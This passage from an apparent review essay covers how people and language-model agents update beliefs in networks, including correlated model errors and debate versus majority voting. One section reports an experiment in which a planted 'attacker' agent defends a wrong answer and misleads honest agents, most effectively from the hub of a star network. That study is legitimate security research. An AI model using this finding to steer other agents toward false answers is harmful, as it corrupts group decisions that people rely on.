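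Participants passed on a colour, not a probability, so averaging becomes a majority rule in which each person picks the most common colour among their neighbours' last guesses and their own. This rule can keep a "clan", a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it, on one colour indefinitely. Suppose three friends who see one another's guesses, and one outsider's each, all guess yellow. Each counts three yellow guesses against at most one blue, so none of them ever switches, however many people elsewhere guess blue. Bayesian reasoners could switch in some cases, by using the outsiders' guesses to draw conclusions about people further away.

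When a clan had agreed on the wrong colour and Bayesian reasoning would have led its members to switch, the villagers stayed wrong 94.6% of the time and the students 30.3%. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned as Bayesians, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. They also simulated majority updating on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, with clues that were right 60% of the time, and on average 20–25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer. Many people can therefore stay wrong even in a network that Golub and Jackson would call wise, if they share only verdicts.

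In larger networks, neither model fits well. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reports on a similar game run in 47 sessions, with 18 players at a time and clues that were right 70% of the time. Players whose neighbours mostly disagreed with them stuck to their own first guess too often. They also copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Giving people a higher self-weight in the DeGroot model did not make it match the data.

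These habits did the most harm in networks where one person was linked to everyone else. Such groups did no better when more of their clues were right, because the central person often ignored what the others' guesses revealed and the others were slow to follow. In one of these networks, the researchers then gave the central person no clue and told everyone so. This made central people better at passing on the others' information. It eliminated more than 70% of the errors they had made when their own clue favoured the minority colour, and the others copied them more often.

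### Listening and being listened to

In the DeGroot model, listening to more people doesn't increase an agent's influence, and may reduce it by leaving less weight for the agent's own belief. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues tested this in *Influential listeners* (2012) on networks of four people. Each person received a number and had to estimate the average of all four by repeatedly exchanging estimates with others.

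People counted repeated information more than once. Those with many listeners gained influence, but so did those who listened to many others. In an earlier working paper, Corazzini and colleagues reported that the most influential people were those who listened to more others, not those with more listeners. They suggest that people pay more attention to a source that listens widely. Doing so is reasonable at first, but less so in later rounds, when the estimates draw on overlapping information.

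Brandts and colleagues also studied groups of four. They found that people with more listeners had more influence, as DeMarzo and colleagues had predicted, and that their results did not fit the listening explanation. The disagreement is unresolved, but in both experiments a person's position affected how much their information counted, even though everyone's information was equally good.

### More sources, more repetition

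Seeing more of other people's guesses can make a group less accurate. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, recruited 1,040 people online and placed them in 260 sequences of 40. Participants took turns guessing which of two states was true, using a private clue and some of the earlier guesses. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones.

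A participant relying on the private clue alone would have been right 69.2% of the time. Seeing others raised accuracy among the last eight people in each sequence to 77.9% in sparse networks and 73.3% in dense ones. Perfectly rational participants would have been right at least 96.8% of the time by that point in a dense network.

The likely reason is that people treat earlier guesses as independent. In *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2020), the weight a person gives to an earlier clue depends on the number of paths by which it reaches them. Suppose everyone sees the guesses of everyone before them and passes on an exact belief. The fourth person gets the first person's clue directly, through the second person, through the third, and through the second and third in turn, and so counts it four times. The tenth person counts it 256 times. Early mistakes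 therefore do more damage in dense networks.

Dasaratha and He tested this explanation with 624 new participants. The first 32 people in each sequence guessed without seeing anyone else's guesses, and the final participants saw guesses only from that group. This time, the denser network did better because it gave the final participants more independent sources, with 72.5% of final guesses right against 68.2% in the sparse network.

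The experiment supports the claim that people double count, but it does not directly test DeGroot updating. In their theoretical paper, Dasaratha and He note that density does not affect what a large network of DeGroot agents learns. Those agents' weights add up to 1, so repetition changes how much each agent's evidence counts without making the total evidence seem stronger. The participants' behaviour is closer to repeatedly multiplying odds.

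### Less diversity without less error

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

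Seeing others' estimates made the students' answers much more alike and made the students more confident, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, so someone consulting the group afterwards could find close agreement on a range that excluded the truth.

Individuals can still gain from such an exchange. For any set of estimates,

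(group mean − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 130 and 160. Their mean is 110. If each moves halfway to the mean, their guesses become 85, 100, 120 and 135. Everyone is now closer to the truth, and the average squared error has fallen from 1,550 to 462.5, but the mean is still 110. DeGroot updating predicts this result when everyone has equal influence. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual errors had fallen.

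People's estimates may improve most when they first see others' answers. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes online estimation games played in groups of six. On one task, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after participants first saw others' answers, but only to 9.8 after the next round.

### People who hold their ground

Becker's dissertation includes an experiment run with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, published in 2017, in which the group's average did improve. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal. Participants worked in groups of 40 and gave three estimates for each question. Thirteen groups were decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, and 13 were centralised networks, where one randomly chosen person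 had many more links than the rest. Between estimates, people in the networks saw their neighbours' average answer, while a control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

| Change from first to third estimate | Decentralised | Centralised | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group mean | −10% | No reliable change | No significant change |
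| Error of the group median | −12% | No reliable change | No significant change |

Averaging with equal influence would not have changed the mean of the decentralised groups. Becker's explanation is that people who started closer to the truth revised less, so their estimates counted for more.

The DeGroot model shows how this works. Let α_i be the weight that person i keeps on their own estimate. If links are mutual and everyone has the same number of neighbours, who share the remaining weight equally, person i's influence is proportional to

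1 / (1 − α_i)

Suppose half the group keeps a self-weight of 0.8 and the other half 0.5. Each person in the first half then has 2.5 times the influence of someone in the second. Suppose also that the true value is 100, and that the first half's estimates average 100 and the second half's average 120. The consensus is then about 105.7, closer to the true value than the plain mean of 110, even though nobody had to check an answer or identify the experts. If the less accurate half had kept the higher self-weight instead, the consensus would have been about 114.3.

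The participants' revisions fit this account. People with larger first errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because people far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours' average and so have further to move. But it was still 0.25 after Becker controlled for that distance. The decentralised groups in which this pattern was stronger also improved more.

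People seem to have some sense of how much they know, and Becker cites earlier research in which more confident people tended to be more accurate. Confidence is probably most informative before discussion, since the Zurich students grew more confident without the group becoming significantly more accurate. The same concern applies to language models that weight one another by stated confidence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to others' opinions to improve group estimates.

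Becker's results and those of Lorenz and colleagues differ less than they seem to. The Zurich groups were decentralised too, since everyone received the same kind of information about the whole group. Their error also fell slightly, and Becker argues that the experiment was too small to detect a real improvement. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall partly to their questions. One question asked for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The median first guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Students who saw a mean like this raised their low guesses towards the truth.

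### When one person is at the centre

In Becker's centralised networks, the group's mean estimate moved toward the central person's estimate. The change in the mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the initial gap between the central person and the group. The accuracy of the others made little difference, because their sticking to their estimates could not offset the central person's many links.

The central person could improve the group's estimate without being especially accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group averages 90, a central person who guesses 120 is further off than the group but still pulls it towards the truth, while one who guesses 70 pulls it further away. The group's mean and median both became more accurate when the central person pulled towards the truth and less accurate when they pulled away from it. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence (2020)* argues that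 studies reached conflicting conclusions because they looked for a single effect of communication, when the effect depends on the network and on the direction in which the central person pulls the group.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and found that the effect also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This may be because a few huge guesses can distort the plain mean. In the Zurich data, they distorted it so much that it was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. On questions like these, adopting one random person's answer would usually beat the plain mean, but would occasionally be very wrong.

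### How far the results carry over

Becker's decentralised groups improved only modestly compared with the error that remained. Their mean initially missed the truth by 0.69 standard deviations of the first estimates, and by 0.62 after two rounds of exchange. The mean of 40 estimates with independent, unbiased errors would typically have missed by only about 0.16. Most of the error was therefore shared, and the more accurate people's resistance removed only a little of it.

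These exchanges were also short. Becker's participants revised twice, and the Zurich students four times. They had no time to build reputations or to forget where a belief came from, so the results don't show whether accurate people would stay influential over months of contact.

None of these experiments used copies of one mind either. Becker's mechanism needs some members to be more accurate than others and to revise less as a result. If 40 copies of one person had guessed the number of candies, they would probably have made much the same mistake with much the same confidence, so there would have been no better-informed minority to resist revising its guesses.

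## Experiments on how language-model agents update and whether they err together

Unlike people, language models can be copied easily, and many multi-agent systems run on a single model. Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes that agents average what they hear using fixed weights and that their starting errors are independent. Researchers have tested both assumptions on language models, and neither holds up well.

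### The predicted speed, but not the predicted opinion

A direct test of DeGroot updating is to tell agents their trust weights and see whether they reach the consensus those weights predict. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 agents discuss a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. All the agents ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each started out for, neutral or against. Instructions in every round told "self-confident" agents to give their own last view 80% of the weight and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest split equally among their neighbours. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano scored the stance of each message, and the researchers rescaled the scores from 0 to 1.

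The agents usually came to agree. In 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final scores averaged 0.083, whereas in the Bitcoin runs it had started at about 0.4. It stayed higher, at 0.165, in 108 runs where the instructions called agents self-confident or open-minded without giving numbers. The speed of agreement also matched the theory. Under DeGroot updating, disagreement should halve every

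ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, which is 6.6 rounds when |λ₂| is 0.9. The researchers varied the networks and self-weights to get a range of eigenvalues, and the measured halving times followed this curve closely.

The DeGroot forecast, which weights each agent's starting opinion by that agent's influence, predicted whether a group would settle on "for", "neutral" or "against" about as well as guessing. It was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

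That result is weaker evidence about trust weights than it seems. The researchers drew starting opinions evenly from the three stances, so a weighted average of 20 of them is nearly always close to neutral, whatever the weights. The forecast's failure mainly shows that the groups moved away from neutral. Another 150 runs are more informative because Yazici and colleagues gave most agents the same starting stance. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, opinions drifted towards approval instead.

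A weak pull towards one opinion could explain why the agents converged at the expected speed but not on the expected opinion. Suppose that in every round the agents average as instructed and then move 2% of the way towards a view that the language model favours. Disagreement is then multiplied by 0.98 × |λ₂| each round. With |λ₂| at 0.9, it halves in 5.5 rounds instead of 6.6, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. But after 80 rounds the starting opinions have 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%, of the weight, and the favoured view has the other 80%.

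### A pull towards the model prior

A model prior is the opinion a model drifts towards on a topic, whatever position its instructions assign. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of this drift. They ran groups of 30 agents, built on small open versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each agent was assigned a stance between −1 and 1, which its instructions restated before every post. Before posting, the agent read up to ten posts by agents it followed and wrote itself a short justification. A text-comparison model scored each post by whether its meaning was closer to a sentence supporting a claim about the topic or to one denying it.

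The researchers fitted eight update rules to these scores and tested them on runs that they had kept out of the fitting. The main rule was

p_i(t+1) = λ_self p_i(t) + λ_neigh × (mean of the neighbours' opinions) + λ_0 p_i(0) + λ_b b

where b is the model prior and the four weights add up to 1. Without the last term, this is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and without the last two it is DeGroot updating. Other versions gave more weight to like-minded neighbours or left neighbours out.

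Adding the prior reduced the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by 81–88% for Llama, 56–66% for Qwen and 14–85% for Gemma, depending on the topic. The reduction was smallest for Gemma on climate change, where the prior also made predictions of the full spread of opinions about 12% worse. Adding a pull towards starting opinions made almost no difference. Giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours cut the error by at most 15%, and had almost no effect once the rule included the prior.

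Rules that ignored neighbours predicted about as well as the full rule. Probine and colleagues also tried giving every link its own trust weight, as a full trust matrix does. On new runs, this lowered the error slightly for Gemma on vaccines but raised it for Llama on climate change.

The fitted weights determine how much of the final opinion comes from the prior. Call that share x, and suppose opinions have settled, so another round leaves x unchanged. An agent's own last opinion and its neighbours' opinions each contain the share x, its starting opinion contains none, and the prior term adds λ_b. So

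x = (λ_self + λ_neigh) x + λ_b

and because the four weights add up to 1,

x = λ_b / (λ_b + λ_0)

For Llama on climate change, λ_b is 0.3086 and λ_0 is 0.0203. The prior therefore supplies about 94% of every agent's final opinion, and starting opinions keep about 6%. The model prior in this case is 0.675, so a group that starts completely opposed to the claim (−1) ends up at 0.57, and one that starts completely in favour (+1) ends up at 0.70. The same calculation for all nine combinations gives:

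| Model | Topic | Weight on neighbours (λ_neigh) | Weight on the prior (λ_b) | Share kept by starting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Climate change | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 0.02 | 0.37 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate change | 0.02 | 0.31 | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 0.004 | 0.29 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 0.04 | 0.26 | 11.9% |
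| Qwen3 | Climate change | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 | Gun control | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Vaccines | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.7% |

The formula for x does not include the weight on neighbours. Neighbours affect only whose starting opinions make up the small remainder. Mathematically, the prior acts like an extra agent that never updates and that every other agent trusts with weight λ_b.

On the claim that human activity causes climate change, the drift was towards the truth. All three models had positive priors.

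Probine and colleagues warn that the fitted prior may also reflect the instructions, typical wording and the scoring method. For example, the scorer rates the text that assigned an agent's stance until the agent posts, so the change from a blunt instruction to an ordinary post may by itself look like a move towards a common value. The researchers also rated 100 of Llama's climate posts themselves, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the automatic scores. The scorer recognised strong agreement well but was less reliable on sceptical posts.

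### Pairs of agents

A conversation between two agents makes it easier to separate the other agent's influence from the model's own tendencies. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents running the same model argue for five rounds about 12 statements, ranging from the earth being flat to pizza being better than sushi. After each round, the researchers asked each agent how far it agreed with the statement, and separately with its negation, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to five possible answers.

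They modelled every change of opinion as the sum of four pulls: towards the other agent's opinion, the model's prior, agreement with whatever statement the question contained, and the first speaker's opening stance. In all six models tested, the prior explained more on its own than any other pull. It was close to the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccination and the shape of the earth, and closer to neutral on matters of taste.

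In the two most capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent tended to have a larger effect than the prior. But these models also changed their opinions least, so the other agent's influence was large mainly relative to a weak prior. More capable models may respond more to one another, but two models are too few to establish this.

The tendency to agree varied widely between models. It was strong in Llama, while Qwen leaned towards disagreeing. One version of the open model Mixtral sometimes agreed with both a statement and its negation. A group of such agents could endorse or reject the same claim depending on the wording of the question.

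Brockers and colleagues also showed that further training can move the prior. They trained copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, with a different level of agreement for each copy. The opinion each copy drifted towards shifted to match its training, and the copy trained on strong disagreement drifted towards disagreement. Whether a model's prior lies close to the truth therefore depends on how developers trained it.

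Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Two models produced different patterns of opinion change under comparable conditions. Groups converged more easily when agents with different opinions had more links to one another. An agent that rejected its neighbour's argument moved one step further from that neighbour's opinion, which cannot happen under averaging.

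### One agent that defends a wrong answer

Abedini and colleagues used questions with known answers, 100 on everyday reasoning from the CommonsenseQA dataset and 100 from ToolBench on choosing the right software tool for a request. Agents first answered each question alone, then discussed it in groups of four, six or eight for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option after each round. One agent in each group, the attacker, received a randomly chosen wrong answer with instructions to present it as its own belief and keep defending it.

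The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen formula to the agents' reported probabilities afterwards, and it matched them closely, although the agents had never used it themselves. R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. When fitted to rounds 0–7, the formula predicted rounds 8–10 with an R² between 0.77 and 0.97. It fit least well for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, whose reported probabilities changed more erratically.

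The attacker's position made a large difference. The researchers took questions that all the honest agents eventually got right when no attacker was present, and counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer but finished with a wrong one when an attacker joined. In groups of six, the rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star network, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf (an outer position) of a star.

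The formula predicts this order. Suppose that each honest agent's settled belief gives half its weight to its own starting belief and half, in equal parts, to what its neighbours believe. If the attacker is the hub, the others hear nobody else, and its answer gets 50% of the weight in their beliefs. In a complete network, the attacker is one of five voices. Its share x in each honest agent's belief satisfies

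x = ½ (1/5 + 4x/5)

which gives about 17%. From a leaf, the attacker can reach the other leaves only through the hub, and its share in the honest agents' beliefs averages 7.5%. The observed rates count lost answers instead of shares of belief, so only the order is comparable.

Vulnerability also depended on the model. In one setting, with a highly stubborn and persuasive attacker, the rate averaged over the three positions was 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.49 for Ministral 3 14B. Larger groups generally lost fewer answers, but group size helped least when the attacker was the hub. Setting trust weights by performance on questions with known answers also helped in most cases.

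### Predicting in advance and fitting afterwards

These results seem to conflict. Probine and colleagues found a negligible pull towards starting opinions, but a rule that depends on that pull fitted Abedini and colleagues' data very well. Yazici and colleagues could not predict the final opinion from the starting ones.

Part of the difference comes from the method. Yazici and colleagues set the weights beforehand, so they had nothing left to adjust. Abedini and colleagues chose the stubbornness, self-weight and trust weights that best matched the beliefs already observed, and many rules can fit beliefs that move smoothly to a resting point. Even their test on later rounds is fairly lenient. Beliefs in their groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also have done well.

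The origin of the starting opinions probably matters more. In the opinion studies, instructions assigned each agent a stance that its model might not favour, and the agents moved from that stance towards the model's prior. Abedini and colleagues' honest agents started from answers they had worked out themselves, so returning to the starting belief was nearly the same as returning to the model's own view. On this reading, agents in both sets of experiments went back to roughly what the model would have answered alone.

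A shared prior may also explain why the network mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other. If every agent drifts towards the same prior, it makes little difference who listens to whom. But when one agent is instructed to keep defending a different view, the network affects how many others adopt that view.

Most of the opinion topics, such as Bitcoin, also have no agreed correct answer, so experiments on them can show that agents agree but not whether they approach the truth. Using models to score the opinions can also introduce errors. If gpt-5-nano scores cautious wording about Bitcoin as mild opposition, a group that only becomes more cautious will appear to turn against it. Abedini and colleagues' agents report probabilities, which need no outside scorer but may not reflect how easily an agent would change its answer.

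### Different models, the same mistakes

If agents tend to return to what their models would have answered alone, a group's accuracy depends heavily on whether those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this in more than 350 models. On questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, most questions had nine wrong options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

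When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Some pairs matched for no known reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

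More accurate models had more similar errors. In the researchers' regression for HELM, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation below average, the figure is 52%. More accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, but a second opinion from another accurate model catches a smaller share of them.

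The same overlap affects models that check other models' work, because a grader that makes the same mistake as another model marks the wrong answer as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Some of this overlap could come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option may mislead even models that have little in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They collected five answers per question from each of 38 models, including some recent frontier models, on ten benchmarks. They then calculated how many errors each pair of models should share, given the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. Many pairs still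 shared more errors than expected.

The excess was larger for models that write alike. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by compressing pairs of replies to open-ended prompts as computer files, since two replies with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. The excess averaged 17% of its possible maximum among the model pairs with the most similar patterns and 9% among those with the least similar. It did not rise with similarity of meaning, so two models can express different ideas in open-ended replies and still make the same mistakes elsewhere.

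Their correction helps explain why two particular models err alike, but it does not help a group that averages. If all models are equally prone to the same wrong answer, the corrected measure shows no excess, but averaging still cannot remove the error.

Language models also make similar errors when they forecast real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. By the shared-error formula, three forecasters with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be exactly comparable. When an event surprises everybody, all forecasts miss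 in the same direction, which raises the correlation even among forecasters who work separately.

Models also err together on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 voters erred independently and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

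### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model have even more in common. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much their errors overlap on questions that require rough estimates of quantities. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions. Each model worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies, which at first answered separately. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 has an error of +1 if the true value is 1,000.

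They split each error into two parts. One was the average error of that model on that question, which all its copies share, and the other was whatever differed from copy to copy. In the median model, the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance. The remaining parts were uncorrelated, so the copies did behave like independent draws, but around the wrong value. With r = 0.906, the shared-error formula makes 30 equally influential copies worth

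30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent agents. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error of a single copy by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Groups of people also share errors, but apparently less so. Becker's figures for decentralised groups imply that roughly a third of the average squared error of individual estimates was common to the group, although the questions and methods differed.

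All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which skewed their answers towards about a million. This tendency explains only about 17% of their shared error. The rest may come from similar training text or the wording of the questions. Mistakes in the answer key matter less, because Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers and removing those questions changed little.

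Making copies of a model answer more variably did not help much. In four of the models, raising the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers. The error of a ten-copy team changed by about 1% at most, because the answers were still spread around the same wrong value.

Discussion narrowed the spread instead, but it improved accuracy just as little. After the copies had read one another's answers and revised their own twice, the spread within teams of five was 93% smaller, but the shared error was almost unchanged. In 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number on at least half the questions. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that took part in discussion.

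Combining different models worked somewhat better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error, on average, than teams made of copies of one of the five. But they did not clearly beat the best of the five, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. For this set of models, choosing an accurate model mattered more than combining different ones.

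Averaging copies can still reduce error when their answers vary a lot compared with the error they share. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, a team of 30 copies of gpt-oss-20b had 22% less error than a single copy. All of these models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning and gave them no way to look anything up. Longer reasoning or access to reference figures might correct the shared error, which averaging and discussion failed to do.

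## Experiments that score groups of language models against known answers

When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a small model discuss their estimates, the copies came to agree but were hardly more accurate. Discussion might help more on questions that require reasoning, because agents can spot mistakes in one another's working. Multi-agent debate is based on this idea. Several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The majority's final answer usually becomes the group's answer.

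When agents debate and then vote, both the debate and the vote could improve accuracy. A vote can help even if the agents never communicate, so comparing a debating group with a single agent doesn't show whether the debate helped.

### Voting without the conversation

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the two effects separately. They gave five copies of a small model the same question and took a majority vote on the first answers. They also let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds before voting. The table gives the percentage of questions that groups got right. Its debate results come from two-round debates in which every copy read all the others' answers.

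| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, vote only | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote only | Llama 3.1 8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
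| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Picking the better chatbot reply (HH-RLHF) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

With Llama, voting on the first answers was more accurate than debate on five of the seven benchmarks. With Qwen, debate was more accurate on four, each by less than 3 percentage points, but trailed voting by 23 points on arithmetic. A single agent averaged 72% with Qwen and 62% with Llama, so debate would have looked useful if compared only with one agent. Longer debates were less accurate on average. In a smaller check with three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored within 2 points of each other on all four benchmarks.

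Earlier studies had reported clear gains from debate, but Choi and colleagues suggest that some of those gains came from the software that extracts the final answer from an agent's text. With one earlier method, debate scored 75% on the school maths problems and voting scored 67%. When the agents had to put their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting scored 94%.

### Why neutral updating doesn't help on average

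The same paper offers a theorem to explain these results. In its model, each agent keeps a running count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself. Its new belief in the right answer is therefore a weighted average of its old belief and the fraction of the answers it just heard that were right. This is close to DeGroot updating, except that agents hear answers instead of probabilities, and the weight on an agent's own past belief grows every round.

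Suppose all N agents hear one another, and each has a total count of S and a belief p in the right answer. The right answer then has a count of pS. Each of the N agents gives it with probability p, so an agent expects to add Np to that count, and

expected new belief = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

The expected belief in the right answer therefore stays the same from one round to the next. This makes the belief a martingale, like the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games.

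Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so p is 0.6. If all five answer correctly, their belief in the right answer rises to 0.8. If only one does, it falls to 0.4. Belief in the right answer rises in some groups and falls in others, but its average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6.

In this example, a majority vote on the first answers is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent. After one round of discussion, the vote is right 67% of the time. The agents' answers have all shifted in the same direction, so the agents are more likely to make the same mistake.

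The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition because they stay identical. In a line or a ring, agents hear different answers and their beliefs drift apart, so the condition can fail. If the agents differ but all hear one another, individual beliefs can rise or fall on average, but the group's average belief still follows a martingale if the agents' total counts are equal.

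More importantly, the theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a correct proof and a confident but wrong argument count equally. The theorem therefore describes debate among agents that cannot tell good reasoning from bad, but it doesn't show that language models are such agents.

Choi and colleagues compared the prediction with the average accuracy of individual agents after each round of debate. On most benchmarks, accuracy barely changed. Qwen's accuracy on professional medicine, for example, was about 80% after each of five rounds, though on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. These figures start after the first exchange, so they don't show its effect. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone was right 81% of the time, but the debating agents were right 54% of the time after one round. The first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy, which neutral updating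 does not predict, and later rounds didn't restore it.

### Adding the agent's own judgement

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the model to agents that evaluate what they read. After each round, an agent also adds a fixed amount, m, to its counts and divides it among the answers according to its own critique of the arguments. Let δ be the amount that the critique is expected to give the right answer, minus mp, the amount it would give by merely repeating the agent's current belief. Under the same condition as before,

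expected new belief = p + δ / (S + C)

where C is everything the agent adds to its counts in that round. If the agent's critique favours the right answer more than its current belief does, δ is positive and its belief in the right answer tends to rise. If the critique is worse than its current belief, δ is negative and that belief tends to fall.

Even sound critique has a limited effect in this model. In the example above, if each agent adds one unit for its critique and gives 0.8 of it to the right answer, δ is 0.2 and the belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.618 after one round. If δ stays at 0.2, ten rounds raise the belief by about 0.07, because each new round is a smaller share of a growing total. The gains add up roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents also read much the same text, so their answers become more correlated, which weakens the vote. Liu and colleagues use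 these two effects to explain why debates often become more accurate in the early rounds and less accurate later.

The researchers then tried to increase δ through training. A model solved a maths problem several times, and a program picked two of its solutions, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common. The model read both and wrote a new solution. Training rewarded correct final answers, both in the first attempts and after the comparison. They tested the resulting models in groups of five on four maths benchmarks, alongside models trained in a similar way without the comparisons. The table gives the average percentage of problems the groups answered correctly by vote, before and after one round of debate.

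| Model | Ordinary training, before debate | Ordinary training, after debate | Self-debate training, before debate | Self-debate training, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

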